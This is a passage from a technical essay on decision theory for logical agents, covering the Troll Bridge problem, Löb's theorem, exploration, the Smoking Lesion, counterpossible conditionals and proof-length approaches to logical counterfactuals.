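5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2.

This would be a disaster. PA would have refuted crossing, the agent would therefore cross, and PA would have proved something false.

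The error is in line 3. If PA is inconsistent, then PA *proves* that 1 = 2, but it does not follow within PA that 1 = 2. Löb's theorem needs the premise

□(A() = cross → 1 = 2) → (A() = cross → 1 = 2),

and the argument establishes only

□(A() = cross → 1 = 2) → (A() = cross → □(1 = 2)).

Removing the extra □ would require PA to prove □(1 = 2) → 1 = 2, which is equivalent to PA's consistency.

The original proof has no extra box because of the troll. Its line 6 also reaches only □⊥, a statement about what PA proves, but the world program checks whether □⊥ is true and, if so, returns −10 to an agent that crosses. This connects provability to utility, which is what B is about. The world program has no similar rule that makes 1 equal to 2 when PA is inconsistent.

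The same proof structure gives a desirable result in game theory. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let X be the statement that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. If X has a proof, each copy finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's theorem the two copies cooperate. Levine reports that researchers have checked proofs of this kind by machine. FairBot's code makes X true if X is provable, and the troll plays the same role at the bridge, so a logic too weak for the Troll Bridge proof might well be too weak to prove this result too.

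## Troll Bridge for an agent that uses probabilities

*Troll Bridge* also gives a version of the problem for an agent that uses probabilities, and this agent refuses to cross too. The proof-based agent had a reason to stay off the bridge, since it could not prove that crossing was safe. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to cross without such a proof, because it can accept a small risk for a large gain.

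P(cross) is the probability the agent assigns to crossing, and E(a) is the utility it expects conditional on taking action a, as in evidential decision theory.

```
U():
    if A() = cross and P(cross) = 0: return -10
    if A() = cross and P(cross) > 0: return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    if P(cross) = 0: return cross
    if P(stay) = 0: return stay
    if E(cross) > E(stay): return cross
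    otherwise: return stay
```

The agent's first two lines are a chicken rule for probabilities. They cover the cases where computing E(cross) or E(stay) would require dividing by zero. The troll punishes crossing only when the first line causes it, which happens when the agent crosses because it was certain that it wouldn't.

The agent's probabilities, P, respect logic, and PA can prove a limited version of this, which is all the proof below needs: P gives probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. If PA were inconsistent, it would both prove and refute every statement, so P could not also give probability 1 to whatever PA proves. Under the limited version, an inconsistent PA would make P give 0 to every statement, including the statement that the agent crosses.

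### The agent becomes certain of the explosion

Let B again be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". The argument takes place inside PA.

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By line 1, PA refutes "the agent crosses and gets 10" and "the agent crosses and gets 0", so P gives both of them probability 0.
4. If P(cross) > 0, only the outcome −10 can contribute to E(cross), so E(cross) is not above 0.
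5. PA refutes every payoff for staying except 0. If P(stay) > 0, then E(stay) = 0.
6. The agent therefore did not cross because E(cross) was higher. The only other line of its code that returns "cross" is the first, so P(cross) = 0.
7. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
8. Lines 2 to 7 show that, given □B, crossing yields −10. So PA proves □B → B.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent gives B probability 1, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. If PA is sound and P gives positive probability to everything PA does not refute, the chicken rule never fires, for the same reason as before, so the agent chooses by expected value and stays.

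Swapping the first two lines of this agent's code does not fix it, although swapping two lines fixed the proof-based agent. In either order, an agent that has proved B can cross only because P(cross) = 0, and the troll checks for that. Making the agent cross on ties also changes little, because Demski then has the troll punish ties as well, and the proof works in the same way.

### Why this is worse than caution

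Suppose that the explosion costs only 0.000001 instead of 10, and let q be the agent's probability that P(cross) = 0. The agent cannot set q to zero, since that would mean ruling out an inconsistency in PA. If it treated q as the chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth

10(1 − q) − 0.000001q.

With q at 1%, this is about 9.9. It stays positive until q exceeds roughly 99.99999%, so an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it was almost certain of the loss. With the original loss of 10, it would cross only if q was below one half.

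Our agent stays in all of these cases. The size of the loss doesn't matter, because line 4 of the proof requires only that the explosion is worth no more than staying. The prior the agent gives to its own inconsistency doesn't matter either, whether it is one in a million or one half. From B and the code of U, PA proves that the agent crosses only if P(cross) = 0, and from the agent's first line it proves the converse. Crossing and P(cross) = 0 are therefore equivalent, so both have probability q, and the probability of an explosion conditional on crossing is q/q, which is 1.

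An evidential decision theorist could reply that this conditional probability is correct, because this program crosses only when P(cross) = 0. But the program does so only because it decides by conditional probabilities. An agent that used the formula above would cross with P(cross) > 0 and get 10. Demski, who has elsewhere defended evidential decision theory against similar criticism, says those defenses do not work here. The agent had no earlier reason to think crossing was foolish, and even if it thought so, it should not have been certain.

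### The smoking lesion, point by point

The comparison with the Smoking Lesion problem fits this agent better than it fit the proof-based agent, because this agent actually uses evidential decision theory.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | Inconsistent logic |
| Action it produces | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm it also produces | Cancer | The troll blows up the bridge |
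| Reason for holding back | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | A Löbian proof links crossing to the explosion |
| Apparent mistake | Not smoking does nothing about the lesion | Staying does nothing about the logic |

The analogy has the same weakness as the smoking case. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) calls the original smoking problem ill-posed. The problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but evidential agents who know the set-up would not smoke, with or without the lesion, so the correlation disappears among them.

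Philosophers have another reply, the "tickle defense", which Schwarz describes in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of a book by Arif Ahmed. The lesion, or a gene in Schwarz's version, presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and you can feel whether you have that urge. Once you know whether you have it, smoking gives you no further evidence about the gene, so evidential decision theory lets you smoke.

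This defense assumes that the gene works through desire and that you know your own desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that you then choose only whether to *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this, but doubts that a rational agent must know its desires. Decision theory requires an agent to maximize expected utility according to its actual beliefs and desires, which it could do without knowing what they are. In Schwarz's revised case, the gene causes a desire so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene but don't know this, and evidential decision theory tells you not to smoke.

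*Smoking Lesion Steelman* repairs the Smoking Lesion problem by using robots that cannot observe their own utility functions. Half of them, the smoke-lovers, gain 10 from smoking, and the other half lose 1. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys them whether or not they smoke. Each robot values its destruction at −100. The robots are evidential agents that also smoke at random on rare occasions. If smoke-lovers smoked only on those occasions, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and they would start to smoke deliberately. If they all smoked, smoking would be strong evidence of being on the list, and they would stop. In equilibrium, they smoke one and a half times as often as the other robots. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, compared with about 50% for one that doesn't. This difference lowers its expected utility by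 10, which cancels a smoke-lover's gain from smoking. Smoke-lovers therefore almost never smoke, even though abstaining doesn't protect them.

Even this repaired case does not clearly count against evidential decision theory in particular. A commenter changed the payoffs so that smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 if the hunter kills it and −90 if not, while abstaining gives 0. Other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover that uses causal decision theory and thinks it has an even chance of being on the list expects −40 from smoking, so it abstains. One that uses evidential decision theory infers from its smoking that it is a smoke-lover, expects 10, and smokes. The commenter blames the robots' strange ignorance of their own utilities. Another commenter replied that, given this ignorance, abstaining is the right choice.

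The agent in Troll Bridge can know its whole source code and its utility function. It can't establish that its logic is consistent, and better introspection would not change that. The link between action and harm also arises differently than in the smoking problems. There, the agent learns about the link from a population, and a large enough pleasure or a mild enough disease would make smoking worthwhile. On the bridge, the agent derives the link from its own way of deciding, and changing the stakes makes no difference as long as the explosion is worse than staying.

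### An agent that hasn't seen every proof

No real agent has beliefs that respect all of logic, but *Troll Bridge* claims that the result requires only that the agent respect the proofs it has seen and eventually see this one. Uncertainty about logic would then protect the agent only until it sees the proof, because seeing a proof moves the agent's probability for the proven statement to 1, whatever it was before.

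One commenter found a gap in this argument. If □B means "PA proves B", line 3 fails for a limited agent, which may cross because it has not yet found the proof. If □B means "the agent's own search finds a proof of B", line 3 works, but the search finds only finitely many proofs, so the ordinary Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski agreed that □ must have the second meaning and pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for bounded reasoners. That version needs extra assumptions, and a limited search may not find the right proof. The argument for limited agents is therefore less complete than the one for an agent that knows every theorem.

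Another commenter proposed using the delay. A person might think, "I'm generally reasonable, so the troll will probably leave me alone", cross, and stop thinking about it. Demski replied that an agent would need a rule for when to stop thinking. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still poor. And if it wrongly judged a line of thought harmful, it would never find out.

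The commenter then suggested letting the agent return to its earlier beliefs after finding a harmful proof. This could solve Troll Bridge but fail elsewhere. Suppose someone rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent discovers this scheme. An agent that discovers the scheme and then forgets it no longer knows how to earn the reward, and is still punished.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

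The troll punishes the agent only for following the chicken rule, but replacing the rule would cause another problem. If the first line told the agent to *stay* when P(cross) = 0, PA would prove by Löb's theorem that the agent stays, much as in the five-and-ten problem, and the agent would never cross even if there were no troll. The chicken rule blocks this spurious proof but allows the Troll Bridge proof. Demski thinks such spurious proofs are a much more common problem than Troll Bridge.

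A learning agent might avoid both by trying the bridge at random and seeing that it holds. *Troll Bridge* argues that such exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, by way of four instructions:

- take an action if you prove that you won't take it;
- take an action if its probability is 0;
- take an action if its probability is below some small number ε;
- take an action at random with probability ε.

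The first two are the same if P respects logic and gives positive probability to everything that PA does not refute. Raising the cutoff from 0 to ε extends the rule to actions whose conditional probabilities exist but are unreliable. *Musings on Exploration* explains that computing P(o | a) means dividing by P(a), which magnifies any error when P(a) is small. If P(a) is 0.002, an error of 0.001 in P(a and o) shifts the answer by 0.5. The last step, from a cutoff to random exploration, changes only the source of the unpredictability. The agent uses an outside source, such as a coin, instead of acting against its own confident predictions.

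In the comments on *Musings on Exploration*, one participant reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if □X means "X has probability at least 0.95". If X and X → Y are both provable, so is Y, but if each has probability 0.95, Y may have a probability of only 0.90. A rule about near-certainty therefore does not necessarily produce the same self-fulfilling proofs as a rule about proof.

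The exploring version of Troll Bridge avoids this difficulty because its argument still uses actual proofs. The agent faces the bridge repeatedly. Each time, it explores with a small probability, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the earlier code, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. For any round, the agent can reason as follows.

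1. Suppose PA proves that crossing in this round yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. PA also proves that staying yields 0. So unless PA is inconsistent, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. It therefore crossed because it was exploring or because its logic is inconsistent.
4. In both cases the bridge blows up. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, it does, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

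Experience does not protect the agent. Every deliberate crossing pays 10, so it may build up a long and excellent record, but once it finds the proof, the proof overrides the record. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) sketches an earlier version in which the troll punishes only exploration. An agent that starts out expecting the worst crosses only when exploring, and each explosion confirms its fear. One that starts out expecting the bridge to be safe also ends up refusing, once it finds the Löbian argument. Demski had not checked that sketch in detail. (Both posts apply the argument to logical inductors, which have a section of their own.)

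Random trials also show only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, as in the case of the security guard. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes the chicken rule and exploration as ways for an agent to remove the links between its action and anything that predicts it. If an outcome is still correlated with the action, the agent treats the action as the cause. But some of those links are useful, and the commenter lists the troll among the predictors an agent might want to be predictable to.

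### Reinforcement learners and the two tests

An ordinary reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received. A troll can punish such a learner for exploring, even though the learner proves nothing about itself and needs no chicken rule.

Whether the learner succeeds can depend on its initial estimates. Suppose it averages its rewards for crossing and explores in 2% of rounds, crossing in half of those. If it starts out rating the bridge below staying, it crosses only when exploring, gets −10 each time, and learns to avoid the bridge. If it starts out rating the bridge highly, it crosses in 99% of rounds. The troll blows up the bridge in one round out of a hundred, but the learner's average reward for crossing is still about 9.8, so it keeps crossing.

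*Musings on Exploration* takes such cases as evidence that Troll Bridge is unfair. Most methods for balancing exploration against reward have a feature a troll could target. For example, if a method adds a bonus for the information an action would bring, the troll can strike when the bonus is large. The post initially exempts Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objects that this is also randomization, and the post's author agrees that a troll could strike whenever crossing was not the agent's top-ranked action. Even a person might learn to avoid a bridge that exploded whenever they felt like trying something unusual. We learn about causes by experimenting, so the post concludes that we should not expect good results where the environment punishes experiments.

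That conclusion is reasonable for learners that fail because they began with a low opinion of the bridge. It does not cover the agent at the start of this section, which refuses whatever its opinion was. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes two tests for telling a real Troll Bridge from an environment that is merely hostile:

1. The agent fails from every set of starting beliefs.
2. There still seems to be a way out that the agent could take.

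The version in which the troll punishes a reinforcement learner for exploring fails the first test, because an optimistic learner still crosses. If the troll also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, every learner fails, because no one can make the first safe crossing needed to build a record. But this version fails the second test, because there is nothing wrong with a learner that avoids something that has hurt it every time.

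The probabilistic Troll Bridge passes both. The agent refuses to cross whatever its prior, yet the troll would do nothing to an agent that crossed because it thought the risk was worth taking.

The second test also limits what the troll may count as a bad reason. One commenter proposed a troll that punishes anyone who crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski objected that this assumes the point in dispute, since it punishes every agent whose expectations differ from what the agent can prove. Demski would rather the troll punish crossing for a reason that defenders of the decision theory under test would call bad. Crossing because you were certain that you wouldn't is a good candidate.

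## Conditionals whose antecedent is logically impossible

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, or a counterlogical if the antecedent conflicts with logic itself. People can usually do without counterpossibles, but an agent that runs a deterministic program needs one for every option it won't take. The program's output is a mathematical fact, and mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the agent doesn't take those options in any possible world.

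### Why the closest possible world doesn't help

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the closest-world account of counterfactuals described earlier. They disagreed about details such as whether two worlds can be equally close, but both held that if a holds in no possible world, C(o | a) is true for every o, because no world can be a counterexample.

The same result follows from two of the principles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*. Write ⊥ for a contradiction.

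- C(⊥ | a) holds exactly when a is impossible.
- If o entails o′, then C(o | a) entails C(o′ | a).

A contradiction entails everything. So if a is impossible, C(⊥ | a) holds, and therefore so does C(o | a) for every o.

The closest-world semantics normally does much better than the material conditional. But if the agent will take the five-dollar bill, every claim about the result of taking the ten is true under both, so the agent can't use either one to compare the two bills.

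Some philosophers, called vacuists, think this semantics is right about impossible antecedents. Their opponents point to pairs of sentences about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is mathematically impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" sounds true, but "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" sounds false. Timothy Williamson, the best-known vacuist, replies that both are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we judge counterfactuals with a rule of thumb that is generally reliable but fails in these cases.

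Williamson also argues that such examples fail when we think them through. Suppose someone who was asked for 5 + 7 answered "11", but now wrongly remembers answering "13". If this person says "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right", the conditional seems false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of this kind give 0 = 1. So if the number of right answers was 0, it was also 1, and the speaker got the sum right. Williamson thinks we reject the conditional only because the argument against it is more obvious than this one, not because it is stronger.

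Nonvacuists reply that this argument switches contexts partway through, because what we hold fixed under a supposition depends on the conversation. In a logic lesson, we hold the rules of inference fixed and accept whatever follows, so any conclusion can follow from 5 + 7 = 13. When we discuss how someone did on a test, we hold fixed the answer they gave. The conditional may be true in the first conversation and false in the second. *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, by Berto, French and colleagues, likewise defends the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and some are false.

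The agent needs some way to tell the good consequences of an untaken action from the bad ones. Vacuists may be right about the English word "if", but their view doesn't help the agent, because it implies only that counterfactuals can't make this distinction.

### Impossible worlds and how to order them

The simplest nonvacuist theory adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. We can think of an impossible world as a set of sentences that could not all be true together. C(o | a) is true when o holds in the closest worlds where a holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. In some impossible worlds the agent takes the ten and gets $10, and in others it takes the ten and gets nothing, so whether it would get $10 if it took the ten depends on which of these worlds are closer.

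Daniel Nolan, who developed a theory of this kind, compares two impossible worlds, one where every proposition is true and one exactly like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle. The second is clearly more like ours. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Timothy Luke Williamson (not the vacuist Williamson) and Sandgren turn this into a principle they call Localised Impossibility, on which, other things being equal, a world is further from ours the more impossible facts or events it contains. They also follow Nolan in letting some impossible worlds be closer to ours than some possible ones.

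This principle seems to give the right answer for the two bills. The least disruptive impossible world keeps both programs as they are, except that A returns 10 despite its code. The world program then pays $10. In Troll Bridge, the least disruptive world is presumably one where PA is still consistent and the agent crosses even though its search found no reason to, so the bridge holds.

It is less clear what to do about two copies of one program in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both will defect, and one of them considers cooperating. There are two candidates for the closest world:

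- Only this copy cooperates, and it gets 0. Only one run of the program goes wrong, but the same program now gives two different outputs.
- Both copies cooperate, and each gets 2. Two runs go wrong, but only one mathematical fact has changed, namely what the program returns.

Counting impossible events favors the first world, and counting false statements of arithmetic favors the second. The agent's choice depends on which we count, and Localised Impossibility doesn't settle that.

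Neither side of the philosophical debate therefore supplies a closeness relation that an agent could compute. Vacuism's rule is easy to apply but useless for choosing, because it has the agent accept every conditional about an action once the agent has proved it won't take that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as unresolved the question of what makes one impossible world closer than another. Williamson and Sandgren decline to defend a precise ranking. A programmer would have to write one, and would already need to know which facts should still hold when we suppose that the agent acts differently.

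Nonvacuists also disagree about counterlogicals, which some of them still regard as trivially true. If counterlogicals can be false, almost every general principle about counterfactuals seems to have an exception, because we can suppose that the logic behind the principle fails. Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak avoid this by treating the antecedent as a change in what words mean, so that it expresses something possible. For our agent, this might amount to supposing that "this program" refers to a different program. That brings back the earlier difficulty with supposing oneself to be a different kind of agent, since other things may change along with the program.

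### When the past settles the choice

Decision theorists face a similar problem with human agents if the laws of nature are deterministic. For a person, doing otherwise is incompatible with the past and the laws taken together, though it isn't logically impossible. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, you have no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems you should hold both fixed when you compare your options, but doing so leaves only one option.

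Arif Ahmed uses this to argue against causal decision theory in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) discusses a version in which you must choose between two bets on a proposition P about the distant past and the laws. You know that you are determined to take Bet 2 if P is true and Bet 1 if P is false.

| | P is true | P is false |
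|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $1 |
| Bet 2 | $2 | −$10 |

(Their description makes the $1 a loss and their calculation makes it a gain, but the argument works either way.) You can't affect P, and Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But you know that nobody who takes Bet 1 in this situation wins $10. The only results compatible with the past and the laws are $1 from Bet 1 and $2 from Bet 2, so Bet 2 seems better.

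Sandgren and Williamson accept that you would win $10 if P were true and you took Bet 1. They argue that this counterfactual is true but irrelevant, because trying to win the $10 would be trying to break the laws. Their Selective Causal Decision Theory has three steps:

1. Set aside every combination of an action and a state of the world that you know would violate the laws.
2. For each action, rescale your probabilities over the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
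3. Choose the action with the highest causal expected utility under those probabilities, ignoring any action with no states left.

This gives Bet 1 a value of 1 and Bet 2 a value of 2. The theory agrees with ordinary causal decision theory when you don't know that any combination violates the laws. It is meant to recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, but Solomon doubts that it does in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*.

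This would not help an agent that proves things about itself. Suppose the agent has proved that it won't take the ten, and treats its own code as the law it must respect. Every combination that includes taking the ten is then impossible, so step 1 removes them all and step 3 rules out the ten. The agent takes the five, just as it did when it relied on a spurious proof. Sandgren and Williamson designed their theory for people who know what some states would determine but don't know which state is actual.

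*Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes a second case, which concerns only the laws. You are fairly sure that some deterministic theory L is true, and you must either endorse it by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. You want only to be right, so you should obviously endorse L. But on Lewis's account, the closest worlds where you act differently share our past until a small miracle just before the action, so L is false there. Suppose L is true and you endorse it. If you had denied it, L would have been false, so you would still have been right. This reasoning makes denying L at least as good as endorsing it, however confident you are in L.

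Here Williamson and Sandgren do use impossible worlds. They hold the laws and the past fixed while you act differently, so you would be right to endorse L exactly when L is true. For readers who dislike impossible worlds, they suggest treating the bet as about the laws of the actual world, which would be the same whatever you did.

Other philosophers keep the laws fixed and let the distant past vary. Williamson and Sandgren object that, by the same argument, you should then bet against a proposition about the past that you are nearly certain is true. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Brian Hedden instead accepts that the laws or the past counterfactually depend on your action, even though you can't cause them to be different, and takes this as a reason to separate counterfactual decision theory from causal decision theory. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*,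 also attributes the problem to the standard theory of counterfactuals, which requires either a broken law or a changed past whenever anything in the present is different.

Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, draws a similar line between decision theory and the theory of "would". He considers agents who know something about the future because the future event itself caused the knowledge, perhaps through an oracle. Suppose you and your sister each have a Christmas present, and one contains a toy and the other coal. An oracle announces that the toy is in whichever present you will put a sticker on. If you hold the announcement fixed, moving the sticker seems to move the toy. Gallow instead imagines that your choice does not depend on its causal past, and asks what would follow from it. The toy then stays where it is, so you gain nothing by putting the sticker on one present rather than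 the other.

He defines the causal value of an action in terms of your credences, your desires, and a function that gives what would result from the action in each world. He thinks many supposed problems for causal decision theory are problems for our account of that function. This is a fair defense of the theory, but a program that reasons about itself still needs the function.

Gallow also has a diagnosis that fits Troll Bridge well. Two boxes each contain $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw you taking the left one, and $10 if it foresaw you taking the right one. Evidential decision theory tells you to take the left box, and even to pay up to $90 to do so. Gallow replies that both boxes contain the same amount, whatever it is, and that you are mistaking control over what you should believe about the money for control over the money itself. Abram Demski makes much the same complaint about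 the agent at the bridge, with the consistency of PA in place of the money. Soares and Fallenstein would not accept this diagnosis where the predictor runs a copy of your program, because then the prediction must match the choice.

### Bonanno's case for the material conditional

Some causal decision theorists, including Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, answer Ahmed by denying that his cases involve real decisions. If every state of the world settles what you will do, there is nothing to deliberate about. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, starts from the related idea that you can't know what you will choose while you are still choosing, and concludes that deliberation doesn't need counterfactuals.

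His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. The right tap is labelled "c" and the left tap has no label. Bob thinks "c" means cold, but it stands for "caldo", which means hot. He considers two worlds possible. In the first he turns the left tap and gets hot water, and in the second he turns the right tap and gets cold water. "Right → cold" is true in both worlds, so he believes it. "Right → hot" is false in the second, so he doesn't believe it. The material conditional is informative here because Bob turns the right tap in one of the worlds he considers possible.

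Bonanno makes two assumptions about beliefs before the choice.

1. For every available action, the agent considers it possible that it will take that action.
2. The agent's action and its environment are independent. If the agent considers an environment possible together with one action, it considers that environment possible together with every other action. When beliefs come as probabilities, the probability of each environment must be the same whatever the action.

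Once Bob decides on the left tap, he rules out the world where he turns the right one. He then believes both "right → hot" and "right → cold", because both have a false antecedent. So Bonanno gives a different rule for after the choice. "If I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water" is true exactly when Bob believed "right → cold" before he chose.

An agent that proves things about itself can fail to meet these assumptions. Suppose it considers possible whatever PA does not refute. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that the agent won't take the ten, and the agent can find this out before it acts. The first assumption therefore fails, and there is no earlier stage at which PA left the question open. The chicken rule restores the assumption, because under that rule PA never refutes an available action if PA is sound.

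In Troll Bridge, the first assumption holds because PA doesn't prove that the agent stays. Bonanno's second assumption fails because PA proves that the proof-based agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. The agent therefore considers only inconsistency possible if it crosses, and only consistency possible if it stays. If it considered both environments possible for each action, as the second assumption requires, it could weigh the chance of an explosion against the gain from crossing, as Demski thinks it should.

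Bonanno defends this independence with a story about Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul is sure that he isn't one and plans to press it. A friend then tells him about a study in which every psychopath was equally sure. If Paul treats his own confidence as evidence, he should worry that he is one and decide not to press. But the friend adds that every psychopath in the study pressed the button. By the same reasoning, Paul's decision not to press is now evidence that he isn't a psychopath, so he should press after all. Bonanno concludes that agents should not treat their beliefs or choices as evidence while they deliberate.

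Independence also makes the agent ignore links it should arguably use. Bonanno notes that it rules out believing "if I cooperate then my opponent will cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a copy, that belief is correct, and being able to reach it is the main advantage of reasoning by proof. Independence also requires someone to decide which facts belong to the environment. For a program reasoning about mathematics, this is again the question of which facts to hold fixed.

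### Proof length as a measure of closeness

A program can measure the length of a proof. If PA proves not-a, it can prove both a → o and a → not-o vacuously by adding a line or two to the proof of not-a, so these two proofs are about equally long. If a → o also has a much shorter proof, that proof can't be vacuous and may rely on a real connection between a and o.

This idea is behind Scott Garrabrant's "trolljecture", the conjecture that if the shortest proof of a → o is much shorter than the shortest proof of a → not-o, then o is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of a. Garrabrant offered this as a sufficient condition, not a definition. He deliberately left "legitimate" and "much shorter" informal, and did not specify a proof system.

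Sam Eisenstat's first counterexample, described earlier with Troll Bridge, is an agent that takes action 1 only if PA proves that this action yields 10. PA proves that action 1 yields 0 but doesn't prove that it yields 10, so a defender of the proof-length conjecture might object that there is no second proof to compare in length. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* removes this objection by limiting the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols.

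1. The earlier argument still shows that action 1 yields 0. This proof is short, with a length that grows only like the logarithm of n. Making n ten times larger adds at most a roughly fixed amount.
2. Suppose there were a proof of at most n symbols that action 1 yields 10. The agent would find it and take action 1. Since PA is consistent, it would get 10, which contradicts line 1. So there is no such proof.
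3. The agent's search therefore fails, and it takes action 2. PA can prove this by running the search to the end, so it does prove not-a.
4. From not-a, PA quickly proves that action 1 yields 10. By line 2, that proof must be longer than n symbols, so the proof of not-a must be nearly that long or longer.

For large n, "action 1 yields 0" has a far shorter proof than "action 1 yields 10". Under the conjecture, 0 is then a legitimate consequence, although the world program would return 10. The short proof avoids going through not-a, but it still involves an inference backward from the action to the search that caused it, so its shortness does not make it a good guide to what would happen.

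The repaired version in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* turns the comparison into a ratio and allows further premises besides a. Starting from a set of premises that includes a, let d(o) be the length of the shortest proof of o. The value of o is then

d(not-o) / (d(o) + d(not-o)).

If o has a proof of 10 symbols and not-o needs one of 990, o gets 990/(10 + 990) = 0.99. If the premises are inconsistent, both statements have proofs and the ratio is still defined.

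This version handles Eisenstat's original example if we add "PA is consistent" to the premises. We can then derive a payoff of 10 directly from the world program, given that the agent takes action 1. Deriving a payoff of 0 takes longer because it requires Gödel's second theorem, so the payoff of 10 gets a value near 1. But Eisenstat's second counterexample, mentioned earlier, defeats this version too.

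The post's author had already noted the limitation that if the premises quickly lead to a contradiction, both o and not-o have short proofs, so no value can be close to 0 or 1. That seems right for a supposition like 0 = 1, because there is little to say about it. But mathematicians reasoned fairly coherently in naive set theory before Russell found its paradox, even though its axioms lead to a contradiction in a few steps.

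### Valuations for impossible worlds

The pseudonymous forum author Diffractor developed the idea of proof length further in *Counterfactual Induction*, aiming for a market that prices what happens in impossible worlds. Conditional probabilities are unreliable when the condition is very improbable, and Diffractor thinks people don't use them anyway. If we wonder what a lumber shortage in Estonia would do to the price of pencils, we imagine the shortage and see what follows, without first working out how likely it is.

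Suppose PA refutes a supposition a. To measure how plausible a statement x is in the world where a is true, Diffractor first proposes dividing the length of the shortest derivation of a contradiction from a and x together by the length of the shortest derivation from a alone. If a alone takes 1,000 symbols to refute, but a and x together take 50, x gets 0.05. This causes a problem when x is irrelevant to a. Neither x nor not-x then shortens the derivation, so both get 1 and their values add up to 2.

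So Diffractor treats this ratio only as an upper limit. A valuation V gives each statement a number subject to five conditions:

1. V(x) is at most the ratio just described, with an adjustment to the denominator for statements that follow from a by Boolean algebra alone.
2. Statements that are equivalent by Boolean algebra, given a, have the same value.
3. V(x) + V(not-x) = 1.
4. V(a) = 1.
5. V(x or y) is at most V(x) + V(y).

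The fifth condition is subadditivity, which means that the value of "x or y" is at most the sum of the values of x and y. We can refute "x or y" by refuting x and y separately and combining the refutations, so its shortest refutation should be no longer than the shortest refutations of x and y put together. Unlike in ordinary probability theory, the value of "x or y" can be less than the sum even when x and y can't both be true.

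As a result, the market's prices can't always form a probability distribution. Suppose that exactly one of four events will happen, and that every statement naming one, two or three of them as the possibilities has a value of 1/2. This satisfies conditions 3 to 5, and Diffractor assumes that it also satisfies the first two. Four of these statements have the form "one of these three events will happen". Each event appears in three of the four, so their prices would add up to 3 under any probability distribution, but their values add up to 2.

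A trader who sells one share in each statement therefore receives 3 and owes 2, for a certain gain of 1. (In the post, the trader buys the shares, but the seller is the one who profits.) In Diffractor's market, selling a share in a statement is the same as buying a share in its negation, so the trader can also buy a share in each of the four single events. Those shares cost 1 in total under any probability distribution and are worth 2. The market loses 1 either way, whatever probabilities it uses. Diffractor therefore allows prices that are subadditive, like the values.

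Diffractor is fairly sure that a valuation exists for every supposition that Boolean algebra alone can't refute, but can prove this only when valuations have to meet just the first four conditions. It is not known whether subadditivity is compatible with those four. Diffractor asks readers for counterexamples, or for assumptions about how to count proof length that would make the conditions compatible.

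Even if valuations exist, Eisenstat's bounded agent is a problem for them. Let a be "the agent takes action 1" and x be "the payoff is 10". PA has a short proof that action 1 yields 0, so a and x together can be refuted in a number of steps that grows like log n, while refuting a alone takes roughly n steps. When n is large, the first condition therefore forces V(x) close to 0, which is again the wrong answer.

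### Cutting the paths that proofs take

Eisenstat thought the problem was that logic has no good equivalent of cutting the arrows that lead into an action. One proposal on the same forums tries to supply an equivalent by representing logic as a graph. Every statement is a point, and a line joins two statements if a single rule of inference turns one into the other. All the rules replace a statement with a logically equivalent one, so the lines run in both directions. A proof of a statement is a path to it from "true".

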